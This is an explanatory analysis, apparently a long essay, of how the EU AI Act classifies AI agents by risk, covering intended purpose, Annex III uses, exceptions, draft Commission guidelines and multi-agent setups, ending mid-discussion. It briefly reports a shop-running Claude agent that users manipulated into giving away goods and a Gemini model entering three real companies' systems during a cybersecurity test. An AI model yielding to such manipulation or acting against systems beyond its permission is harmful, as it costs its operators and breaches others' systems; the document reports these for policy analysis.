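# Regulating AI agents by system or by action: how risk classification works and where it fails

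## What the law can classify: the model, the system, the tool or the action

Risk classification sorts products into classes that determine how strictly the law regulates them, from no duties to an outright ban. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, classifies AI systems largely by the use their makers intend. Software that scores school exams faces far heavier duties than a spam filter.

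AI agents are hard to classify this way. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with little human involvement between steps. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database, a web browser or a payment service. The same agent may answer emails and pay bills, and the harm it can do depends on which tools it has and what it does with them. It is therefore an open question whether a law on agents should classify the whole system, as the AI Act mostly does, or something smaller, such as each tool or each action.

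### What happens when an agent calls a tool

Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant for its correspondence, and an employee asks it to find out whether the print shop will have the brochures ready by Friday. The assistant consists of a language model, which generates text, and ordinary software around it. The software gives the model the employee's request and a list of available tools, each with a short description and some fields to fill in. The model's output includes a request, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for messages about brochures. The software checks whether the assistant is allowed to do this, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. That input now contains the print shop's address, and the model next generates a request to send a message, with the recipient, subject line and text filled in. The software passes this to the mail server. This step changes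 something outside the system, because the print shop now has a message that the firm cannot take back. The server's confirmation goes back to the model, which either generates another request or ends the task with a report to the employee.

An action is a single tool call with its actual content, such as sending a particular email to a particular printer, rather than "sending email" in general. A permission is what the agent is technically able to do with a tool. For example, a mailbox tool may let the agent read messages but not send them. Runtime is when the agent is working, as opposed to when someone designs, assesses or sells it.

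*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, lists five features that distinguish agents, and the brochure errand has all five. The system breaks a goal into steps, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The guide treats the tool call as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Agents vary in autonomy, from those that wait for a person's confirmation before every action to those that never wait for it.

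The model in this example only produces a request. Other software acts on the mailbox, and it can carry out the request or refuse it. This separation makes it possible to stop a single action. It also means that a limit on permissions, if the software enforces it properly, holds whatever text the model generates.

### Four places to attach a duty

A law can attach duties to the model, the system built around it, the tools and permissions the system has, or each action the system takes. These differ in when someone can check them and what that person can know at the time.

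| Level | What there is to examine | When the check can happen | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model and its abilities | From training until the developer retires it | Which products will contain it, and with which tools |
| System | The product as sold, with its stated purpose | Before sale, and again after a major change | What customers will connect to it and ask of it |
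| Tool or permission | The functions the agent can call and the limits on each | When someone connects the tool or grants the permission | What the agent will do with it |
| Action | One tool call with its content | At runtime just before it takes effect, or afterwards in the logs | What the agent will do next |

Regulators and developers classifying something further down the table have more information but less time to assess it. A laboratory can test a model for months before release, but it cannot know that a software company will later connect the model to a payroll system. Whoever checks an action can see the recipient, the amount and the wording, but has to decide while the agent waits.

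*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment that shows how much a check before sale can miss. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting prices with the aim of making a profit. It lost money, partly because it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost. Months later, with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is a single case, and users found the system easy to manipulate, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But the system did well in one office and badly in another without being altered, and an assessment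 before sale depends on results carrying over to new settings.

Regulators seem to have the most time to act at the model level. The European Commission, the EU's executive, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on the most advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. The Commission's power to intervene may begin later. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Legal experts Soares interviewed disagree over how the Commission's powers to restrict or recall a model apply while it is still in testing and not yet on the market.

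### The AI Act in outline

That difficulty comes from the kind of law the Act is. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares quotes, calls it product legislation, built around when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Under this type of law, the maker of a lift or a toy, for example, must show that it is safe before selling it.

The Act has two main branches. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. For systems there are four levels, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview illustrates with examples:

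- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and harmful manipulation.
- **High risk.** This class covers uses that can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, such as credit scoring or the safety components of surgical robots. It is the most heavily regulated class that the law still permits.
- **Transparency risk.** People must learn that they are dealing with a machine when they talk to a chatbot, and providers must make AI-generated content identifiable.
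- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act adds no rules here, and most AI systems in use in the EU belong to this group.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as the person or company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except for private use. If a software company sells an AI office assistant to an accountancy firm, the software company is the provider and the accountancy firm is the deployer.

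The provider of a high-risk system does most of its work before the sale. It must assess and reduce the risks, use good-quality data, build in logging and human oversight, write detailed documentation, inform the deployer, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The conformity assessment is the pre-sale check that the system meets these requirements. Among the sensitive fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and biometrics, only biometrics currently involves outside assessors; in the other fields the provider checks its own system. After the sale, the provider keeps monitoring the product, the deployer ensures human oversight, and both report serious incidents. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended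 purpose.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most agents, have their own chapter. Their providers have transparency and copyright duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and mitigate that risk. A model falls into this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations or if the Commission designates it. As Nannini and colleagues point out, the law therefore regulates an agent separately from the model it is built on when another company supplies that model, often with the laboratory responsible for the model and the software company for the agent.

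Much of this does not apply yet. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, with enforcement of both from August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due to apply from August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields of Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, a list of product-safety laws. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

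The lawmakers gave missing technical standards and late national authorities as their reasons. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The amendment also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. As of December 2026, no provider of an agent owes high-risk duties in practice, so the argument over how to classify agents is about rules whose effects nobody has yet observed.

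### No category for agents

The Act has no risk category for agents and no definition of them. The 2026 amendment added a list of codes that determine which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to examine, and the list includes "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies". This code does not affect how an agent's risk is classified or what its provider must do.

The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions of system and model "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the Commission's help site for companies, describes an agent as something that takes input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment, for example by issuing function calls. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, because it has some kind of interface,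 count as an AI system. Tools already count at the model level, since a model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether the Commission designates it as a systemic risk.

The word "typically" has caused some unease. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, has also shared the Commission's initial views, and MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reported that they prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. The doubt looks small, because the legal definition covers any machine-based system, whatever its degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element of this definition. They also think lawmakers deliberately chose not to mention agents, because a definition that ignores architecture does not need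 rewriting each time the architecture changes. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems.

The Commission's answer settles whether the Act covers agents, but classifying them is harder. A definition can cover every agent and the law can still classify them badly. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this to happen because the Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the provider and deployer have clearly separate roles. An agent that acquires new tools while in use at a customer's office weakens each of these assumptions.

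The Commission has sounded more confident on some occasions than on others. In September 2026, a spokesperson said of security safeguards for advanced models that the EU already has "everything in place", as Soares reported. In May, the Commission had reviewed the high-risk fields listed in Annex III and concluded that the list needed no immediate change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But it calls its considerations on agents "only preliminary", and it has put out a tender for technical help with evaluating their safety. Whether the Act itself needs reform remains disputed.

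### One office assistant in four configurations

The four levels are easiest to tell apart in a single product. For example, a software company might buy access to a laboratory's general-purpose model and use it in an office assistant that it sells to firms of all kinds in four configurations.

| Configuration | Tools | Permissions | A typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mailbox | Read messages | Summarise this week's mail from suppliers |
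| B | Mailbox | Read and send messages | Agree a new delivery date with a supplier |
| C | Mailbox, applicant records | As B, and open the records | Rank the candidates for a bookkeeping job and mail the list to the manager |
| D | Mailbox, payment service | As B, and pay invoices | Check an invoice that came by mail and pay it |

All four use the same model and nearly all the same software. A and B have the same tool and differ by one permission. A can give its user a wrong or misleading summary, but it cannot send anything. B can write to people outside the firm, who may not know that a machine wrote the message.

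C adds the personnel department's applicant records to B. The ranking needs no further tool, because the model receives the records as input and generates an ordered list as text. A log of C's tool calls would therefore show that it opened some files and sent an email, but the ranking would appear only in the text of that email. Going from B to C is easy in practice. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, guidance for developers, gives a similar worked example, in which a team connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

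D adds a payment service to B and has no access to applicant records. It corresponds to the accounting agents that Nannini and colleagues describe, which extract the figures from an invoice, compare them with the purchase order, route the invoice for approval and trigger the payment. The company that sells D can keep the approval step or let the customer switch it off.

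## How the AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose

Of the four configurations of the office assistant, only C, which ranks job applicants, is high-risk under the AI Act, even though D can spend the firm's money. This follows from Article 6, which defines two high-risk categories. The first covers products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, though four exceptions exclude some systems.

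The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for public consultation, is the fullest interpretation of Article 6 so far. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still rely on the guidelines, whose many worked examples are the best available indication of which systems count as high-risk.

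The provider must compare the system's intended purpose with the two annexes before selling the system or putting it into service, whether or not anyone has used it yet.

### Regulated products

Annex I lists 20 EU product laws, covering products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of these laws, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, the law must require an outside body to assess that product before sale.

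The term "safety component" caused so much doubt that the European Union rewrote the definition in its July 2026 amendment. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for convenience, service efficiency or similar ends does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous. In a lift, for example, software that controls the brakes is a safety component because people could be hurt if it failed, while software that displays waiting times to tenants is only a convenience.

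Two other changes narrow this route. An outside assessment that concerns only radio interference, with no bearing on health or safety, does not count towards the second condition, so such an assessment does not make an assistant built into a wireless speaker high-risk. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I whose products follow their own sectoral law instead of most of the AI Act. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

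The office assistant is neither a regulated product nor a component of one, so its class depends on Annex III.

### Listed uses

Annex III lists specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. A system intended for none of these uses is not high-risk under Article 6(2), however sensitive the field. A personnel department's AI system, for example, is not high-risk under that article unless it is intended for a listed use. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can add to it under certain conditions.

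Employment has two entries. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, as well as allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits and monitoring performance. The European Commission reads these entries broadly. It counts a system as evaluating candidates if the system appreciably influences the choice, even if a recruiter makes the decision. But the entries leave out a good deal of personnel work. They don't cover an assistant that explains company policies to new employees or one that only assigns office space.

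Systems that do the same kind of computation can be classified differently depending on who uses the output and for what. A system that matches people with jobs is high-risk if it ranks applicants for a recruiter, but not if a job seeker runs it to rank vacancies and nobody else sees the results. It is also high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to clients, because it then influences which jobs people get to see.

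Other areas have similar boundaries. Scoring a private person's creditworthiness is a listed use, but scoring a company's is not. The annex excludes software that only verifies identity, such as software at a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. If the software also searches for the face in a criminal database, it performs remote biometric identification and is high-risk.

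Many developers of agents rely on a person's approval as a safeguard, but in paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission takes the position that approval does not affect the system's class. The "only relevant determinant" is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that the provider of a high-risk system must meet, so it cannot also exempt the system from the class. If the provider added a button to C that a manager must press before the list of candidates goes out, C would still be high-risk.

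### Exceptions for limited tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system intended for a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it meets at least one of four conditions. These exceptions exist because some systems help with a sensitive decision without materially influencing its outcome. The European Commission gives examples of systems that qualify for an exception and systems that do not.

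| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Scheduling job interviews around everyone's calendars | Scoring or ranking applications |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work | Proposing a substantially different result |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Checking anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Proposing a new assessment based on criteria inferred from past decisions |
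| (d) A task that prepares for an assessment | Sorting applicants' degrees into standard categories | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

Exception (c) allows more influence than the others. The system may compare a finished decision with earlier ones, and a person may then change the decision based on the comparison. However, the first assessment must already be complete, and the person must review the case properly instead of adopting the system's result.

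The exceptions overlap in places. For example, the draft describes organising CVs in a searchable database as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. A tool that does this qualifies either way, because it needs to meet only one exception.

The European Commission wants all four exemptions read narrowly because they depart from rules that protect fundamental rights. It also treats them as a closed list, so a provider cannot argue that its recruitment system is harmless for any other reason, such as a low error rate. There is no separate test of whether the risk is significant.

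According to paragraph 71, the type and degree of human involvement may help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, or that the system only improves work a person has finished. This involvement is only evidence, so a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring a person to take part.

Because of these exceptions, classification under the Act already depends partly on the task, so the same product in the same field can be either exempt or high-risk. One of the draft's examples is a system that writes job descriptions. It is exempt if a recruiter supplies the duties and required qualifications and the system turns them into text. It is high-risk if the system itself works out which qualifications the job needs, because that choice affects who can get the job.

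The provider describes a system's tasks before sale, but the whole system gets a single class. If a recruitment assistant both schedules interviews and scores applicants, the scoring makes the entire assistant high-risk, including the scheduling. Nobody classifies the individual actions it takes at runtime, such as adding a calendar entry or sending an email.

The draft is unclear about how the exceptions apply to agents. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A provider therefore can't split C into separate modules for extracting skills from CVs, comparing them with the job and sorting the results, and then exempt each module separately. Paragraph 75 extends this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 drops that condition and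 denies the exceptions to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, this would make an interview scheduler high-risk just because it is part of such a system. The wording seems more likely to be careless than deliberate, since paragraph 90 refers back to a passage about a different subject, and the final version ought to clarify it.

### Profiling removes the exceptions

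A system intended for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it can be done without judging them or predicting anything about them.

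The European Commission illustrates the rule with a system that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions, which could fall under exception (c). But if the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews, it profiles them and loses the exception. This applies even though the recruiters are not the job applicants whom the high-risk listing is meant to protect.

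The profiling rule only removes exceptions, so profiling does not make a system high-risk if no listed use applies. In their overview of common agents, Nannini and colleagues note that sales agents may profile potential customers, which makes data protection law apply, but they do not class these agents as high-risk.

### What the provider has to record

A provider that relies on an exception avoids the high-risk duties, and so do its customers, but the provider must document its assessment before the sale. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and the listed use that applies, explain which exception the provider claims and why, and show that the system does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database, and the Commission encourages prospective customers to look it up there.

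When the European Union cut paperwork in 2026, it shortened the registration entry but kept the duty to register, which it considers crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Authorities can still request the full assessment. If they find that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the rules, they can order the provider to comply and impose a fine.

These duties apply only to providers that claim an exception. A provider that concludes its system falls under no listed use has nothing to register under Article 6. The database will therefore contain interview schedulers and tools that check professional licences, but no agents like D.

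### The four configurations

Suppose the software company's manuals and sales material describe only the typical task of each configuration, since a product advertised for every kind of work may count as high-risk.

| Configuration | Stated task | Listed use | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Summarise mail from suppliers | None | No |
| B | Agree delivery dates by mail | None | No |
| C | Rank applicants for a job | Recruitment and selection, point 4(a) | Yes |
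| D | Check and pay invoices | None | No |

C falls within point 4(a), where Nannini and colleagues also place agents that screen and rank applicants. None of the exceptions applies. Ranking is more than a narrow procedural task, and a list of the best candidates is a specific evaluation, so producing one is more than preparatory work. No person has completed an assessment that C could improve or compare with earlier ones. C also uses personal data to judge how well people would do a job. This is profiling, which would rule out an exception anyway.

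D does not need an exception, because Annex III does not list paying invoices. In the same overview, Nannini and colleagues treat accounting agents as high-risk only if they assess creditworthiness. D could become high-risk if its provider also offered it for checking customers' creditworthiness, but only if those customers were people, including self-employed people. However, the European Commission does not regard a credit score for a small-business owner as an evaluation of a person if the score uses only business data.

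An agent's tools are therefore a poor guide to its class. D can empty the firm's account, yet it is in the same class as A, which can only read mail. If A's provider had sold it to rank the job applications arriving in the mailbox, A would be high-risk with that same single permission. A program that only outputs a ranked list of applicants is high-risk, while an interview scheduler that reads calendars, books appointments and writes to those applicants is exempt.

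### The case for classifying by purpose

A provider knows a system's intended purpose before selling it, so it can compare its product description with two of the Act's annexes and work out its duties while it can still change the design. The resulting class is the same in all member states. If the class depended on what the agent did once a customer was using it, classification would come too late for duties that shape the product itself, such as choosing training data or building in logging.

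A system's purpose is also a good guide to the kind of harm the Act is most concerned with. The European Commission justifies the entry on recruitment on the grounds that hiring decisions control access to a livelihood and that employers know far more about the process than applicants do. An unfair ranking harms applicants in the same way whether the manager gets it from an agent with ten tools or in a spreadsheet. D's mistakes can cost a firm a lot of money, but that loss is not in itself harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

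Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, offer a more theoretical defence. They interpret the Act's risk classes as the result of two balancing decisions. The first weighs the possible harm to fundamental rights against the system's intended purpose. They give the example of software that infers employees' emotions, which the Act bans at work unless it is used for medical or safety reasons, in which case it is high-risk. The technology and the intrusion are much the same in both cases, so only the purpose justifies the milder class. The second decision weighs the benefit of regulating against the burden on companies and authorities. Minimal-risk systems may carry some risk, but the Act leaves them alone because the lawmakers judged that the burden of rules would outweigh the benefit.

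Much of the appeal of classifying systems by intended purpose is that it keeps the burden low. Even within the eight sensitive areas, the European Commission expects most systems not to be high-risk. An agent that answers questions about holiday entitlement, for example, does not need a conformity assessment, and a law that required one would be hard to defend.

These arguments are strongest for systems that help make decisions about people, and weaker for agents whose main danger is what they can do with their tools. If D pays a forged invoice, or an agent with access to a customer's files deletes them, the harm has little to do with any use listed in Annex III. The provider would have no high-risk duties, however broad the agent's permissions were.

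### How well providers can classify their own systems

Knowing the duties before sale is an advantage only if providers classify their systems correctly. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied how employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff applied the Act's risk classes. They turned the rules into an online questionnaire, had two legal experts check it, and added definitions, examples and a contact for expert advice. Eleven employees first used it under observation, each on a real AI project of their own. Another 67 then used it alone while the software recorded which help features they opened.

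In the first group, half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help. In the second, 21 of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the one on Annex I. To answer it, users must know whether one of 20 product laws applies and whether that law requires an outside assessment, which few can be expected to know. The observed group also struggled with the term "safety component", which lawmakers have since redefined.

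The Annex I question is easy for a typical office agent. The more important finding is that people whose systems had a clear purpose and context answered with greater confidence, while people whose systems had many functions or unfinished designs often struggled. Most of the eleven observed projects were fairly specific, such as detecting fights on trains or monitoring the voltage in a power grid. A system that sorted incoming requests and triggered further steps came closest to an agent. A general-purpose agent would presumably be harder to classify than any of them.

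Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how often people chose the correct class. They mention earlier work by Hanif and colleagues that looked at accuracy, but it used a draft of the law. The participants in Schnitzer's study all worked for one company and finished before February 2025, more than a year before the Commission's draft guidelines came out. The guidelines may well help, since users opened definitions and examples most often. Only about 9% clicked on the expert contact, though its availability received the highest score in the questionnaire.

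Providers may misclassify a system out of self-interest as well as confusion, because a lower class means fewer duties and they make the first assessment themselves. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses a way of measuring risk because it gives a low result. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but neither the Act nor the Commission has specified how to calculate it. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so this concern is still theoretical.

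The European Commission's closed list of exceptions would give providers less room to exempt their own systems. To exempt a recruitment tool, a provider would have to show that it performs one of four kinds of task, and could not rely on a low estimate of the probability of harm. But the provider also describes the task, and it can call a ranking a "sorted overview". An authority that suspects a misleading description would have to examine the system's output.

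## When an agent is sold for any purpose

Many agents have no stated task that a provider could compare with Annex III. Suppose the software company stops selling its office assistant in four configurations and instead offers one general assistant that can read and send email. The company advertises help with everything in the inbox. A manager who receives job applications by email can therefore ask the assistant to rank them, although the company has neither mentioned nor excluded recruitment.

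In its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission holds the company responsible because of this silence. Part of the software industry objects that this conflicts with the legal definition of intended purpose, and that the Act makes the customer responsible instead.

### What a broad description implies

Paragraph 12 of the draft covers systems with several purposes and general-purpose AI systems, which are built on a general-purpose model and can do many kinds of work. Such a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission then deems the intended purpose to include high-risk uses, in particular where these are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

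Everything the provider tells its customers counts as evidence, including the contract, usage policy, advertisements and technical documentation. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. If the company's terms ruled out recruitment but a video on its website showed the assistant picking the three best applicants, the assistant would still be high-risk. The provider has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials.

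Law firms have warned clients about this. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes that broad disclaimers and generic contractual exclusions will not keep a system out of the high-risk class. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) says the rule effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems, such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers of general-purpose AI advertise uses in recruitment or public-sector decisions, and that they may not be able to disclaim those uses in their terms.

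The presumption depends on how the provider presents the product, so it should not affect a narrow product that happens to use a versatile model. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, an association of small software developers, asks the European Commission to confirm this and to let the stated purpose decide the class, whatever the underlying model could do in theory. Paragraph 12 already seems to allow for that. In a footnote on recruitment, the Commission explains that a system for comparing tenders does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate an offer from a self-employed person, provided it does not end up judging the person instead of the offer. By the same logic, configuration A would stay outside the high-risk class if the company sold it only for summarising supplier mail, even though its model could rank applicants.

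### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The Act's definition of intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states. In paragraph 10, the Commission contrasts intended use with reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. If the company consistently excludes recruitment and a manager uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, the company may well have foreseen this, but it is still misuse and does not change the intended purpose.

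Paragraph 12 blurs this distinction by treating a foreseeable use as a sign of what the provider intended. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a position paper from an association of business software companies, argues that this makes classification depend on what a system can do rather than what its provider intends it for. General-purpose systems can serve many purposes, so on BSA's reading almost all of them would be high-risk.

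This overstates what the Commission wrote. Foreseeability matters only after a provider has presented its system as suitable for almost anything and has not limited its use. If a company offers an agent for all office work, a manager who has it rank job applicants is using it as offered, not misusing it.

BSA wants the Commission to remove the wording about feasible and foreseeable uses, but that might hurt its own members. The sentence before it would remain, and under that sentence a broadly presented system counts as high-risk whether or not it is capable of any listed use. The feasibility wording gives a reason to leave out of a system's deemed purpose the uses it cannot perform, such as searching a crowd for a face when the system is an assistant that can only handle mail.

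The word "specific" in the definition is a bigger problem for the Commission's reading. A provider that promises help with everything specifies no context, so one could argue that it intends none of the listed uses. This interpretation is arguably closer to the wording of the Act, but it would let a provider escape the high-risk rules by being vague, while a competitor that openly described its recruitment feature had to comply. In paragraph 11 the Commission asks for a description that leaves no ambiguity about the intended use, and the Court of Justice would probably be reluctant to reward ambiguity. The Commission's reading is persuasive where a provider really does advertise its agent for every kind of work, but less so where the provider only describes functions, such as reading and answering mail, and mentions no field.

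### Excluding high-risk uses or complying with the rules

The company that sells the general assistant can exclude the high-risk uses or meet the high-risk requirements.

To exclude high-risk uses on paper, the provider would have to name every use listed in Annex III that a mail assistant could serve, such as ranking job applicants, monitoring employees' performance, marking exam answers and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. It would also have to keep all its advertisements and customer stories consistent with those exclusions. This is probably much cheaper than a conformity assessment, and customers who never wanted these uses lose nothing.

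However, the assistant stays the same. A manager who has not read the terms can rank applicants as easily as before, and the applicants are protected only to the extent that the company enforces its terms. In its answer to the consultation, BSA reasonably asks for clear examples of when limits in contracts and documentation are consistent enough. The draft has over 130 pages of examples, according to WSGR Data Advisor, but paragraph 12 has none.

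The company could also try to block these uses technically, for example with software that checks each request and refuses to evaluate applicants. In paragraph 12 the Commission asks only for a clear description of the limits, but a block would be good evidence that the company means what it writes.

BSA is right that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use. A manager can paste in twenty job application letters without saying what they are and ask which writers seem most careful with numbers. A filter strict enough to catch such requests would also block harmless ones, such as scheduling interviews, which the Act exempts.

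If the company complies instead, the high-risk duties cover the whole assistant, because it gets only one class. The company would have to assess risks and test accuracy for every listed use it had not excluded, including uses that hardly any customer wants. A florist who used the assistant only to order roses would become the deployer of a high-risk system and would have to ensure human oversight. The duties might also protect people less than they appear to, because the company checks its own product for most of these uses and may not examine any of them closely if it has to assess hiring, exams and credit at once.

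The rule has an odd effect on agents that are dangerous because of their tools. If the company sells configuration D for checking and paying invoices, it has no high-risk duties. If it sold the same agent as an all-round assistant, without exclusions, D would be high-risk because it could also rank the job applications in the mailbox. The company would then have duties on logging, human oversight and cybersecurity that would help against a forged invoice. It could avoid these duties by consistently excluding recruitment and the other listed uses, even though D could still empty the firm's account.

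### Several agents with one purpose

An employer can also get a ranking without buying any single product that ranks people. Suppose a firm links four agents. A converter turns CVs into a table, a scorer scores each row against the job description, a mailer sends the manager the five candidates with the highest scores, and a scheduler books interviews with the people the manager picks. The converter would probably be exempt on its own, because it only organises information.

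Under paragraph 75, the European Commission would treat the converter, the scorer and the mailer as one high-risk system because their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. The converter would lose its exemption within that system.

Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed the outputs that influence an individual case. The scheduler may qualify because it starts work only after the manager has chosen. The converter does not qualify, because the scorer relies on its table. A fifth agent that only answered suppliers' mail would be outside the high-risk rules altogether, since it contributes nothing to recruitment.

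Responsibility is harder to assign if four different companies supply these agents. BSA fears that the maker of a harmless product could be given high-risk duties because someone further down the supply chain built it into a recruitment tool. Paragraph 75 does little to support this fear. It is about how the combined system is classified, and the firm that links the agents gives that system its purpose.

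BSA has a better case against paragraph 90, which, read literally, would make the converter itself a high-risk product. The maker has to classify the converter before selling it, and cannot know then what a customer will later connect to it. BSA proposes that whoever puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use should become the provider. This seems the right solution for components.

BSA also complains that "genuinely separable" and "material influence" have no clear boundaries, and that "material influence" could cover an entire business process. DLA Piper expects similar trouble because a tool marketed as support may in practice determine who gets an interview, especially if it filters applications early or in large numbers. The firm suggests that material influence may have to be judged by how customers use a system. If so, a provider could not be sure of its system's risk class before selling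 it.

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society organisation, is more worried about systems escaping the rules. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, it wants any system that materially influences decisions to remain high-risk, even if one of the exceptions appears to apply. It also thinks some of the Commission's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class. People who formally make the decision may rely too heavily on the system's recommendations (automation bias), as when a manager who receives five names from the mailer never looks at any others.

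In the example, the firm linked its agents in advance. A general agent could make such a link itself during a task, by passing the CVs to another company's scoring agent and using the result. Paragraph 75 still requires an intended high-risk purpose, but neither agent's provider has stated one, and only the manager who asked for the ranking intended it for recruitment.

### When an employee asks for a ranking

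Suppose a manager at an accountancy firm asks the general assistant to rank 40 applicants for a bookkeeping job. Until then the firm has been a deployer. Because the manager acts on the firm's behalf, any new duties the request creates would normally fall on the firm.

Article 25(1) of the Act, which the European Commission summarises in paragraph 14, lists three ways a deployer or other third party can become a provider: putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, making a substantial modification to one, or changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third, in point (c), expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

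DLA Piper reasons that the user of a multi-purpose system decides what to use it for, so the user defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. BSA goes further, treating any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer as a change of purpose under point (c). It argues that providers may be unable to control or even see such uses. The employer, by contrast, knows that it is hiring. The wording of point (c) also somewhat supports this side, because it presupposes that a general-purpose system can be on the market without being high-risk.

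But the provider sets the intended purpose, and a customer does not change it simply by using the product. Point (c) applies only if the customer has modified that purpose. If the software company offered help with everything in the inbox, the manager does not seem to have modified it.

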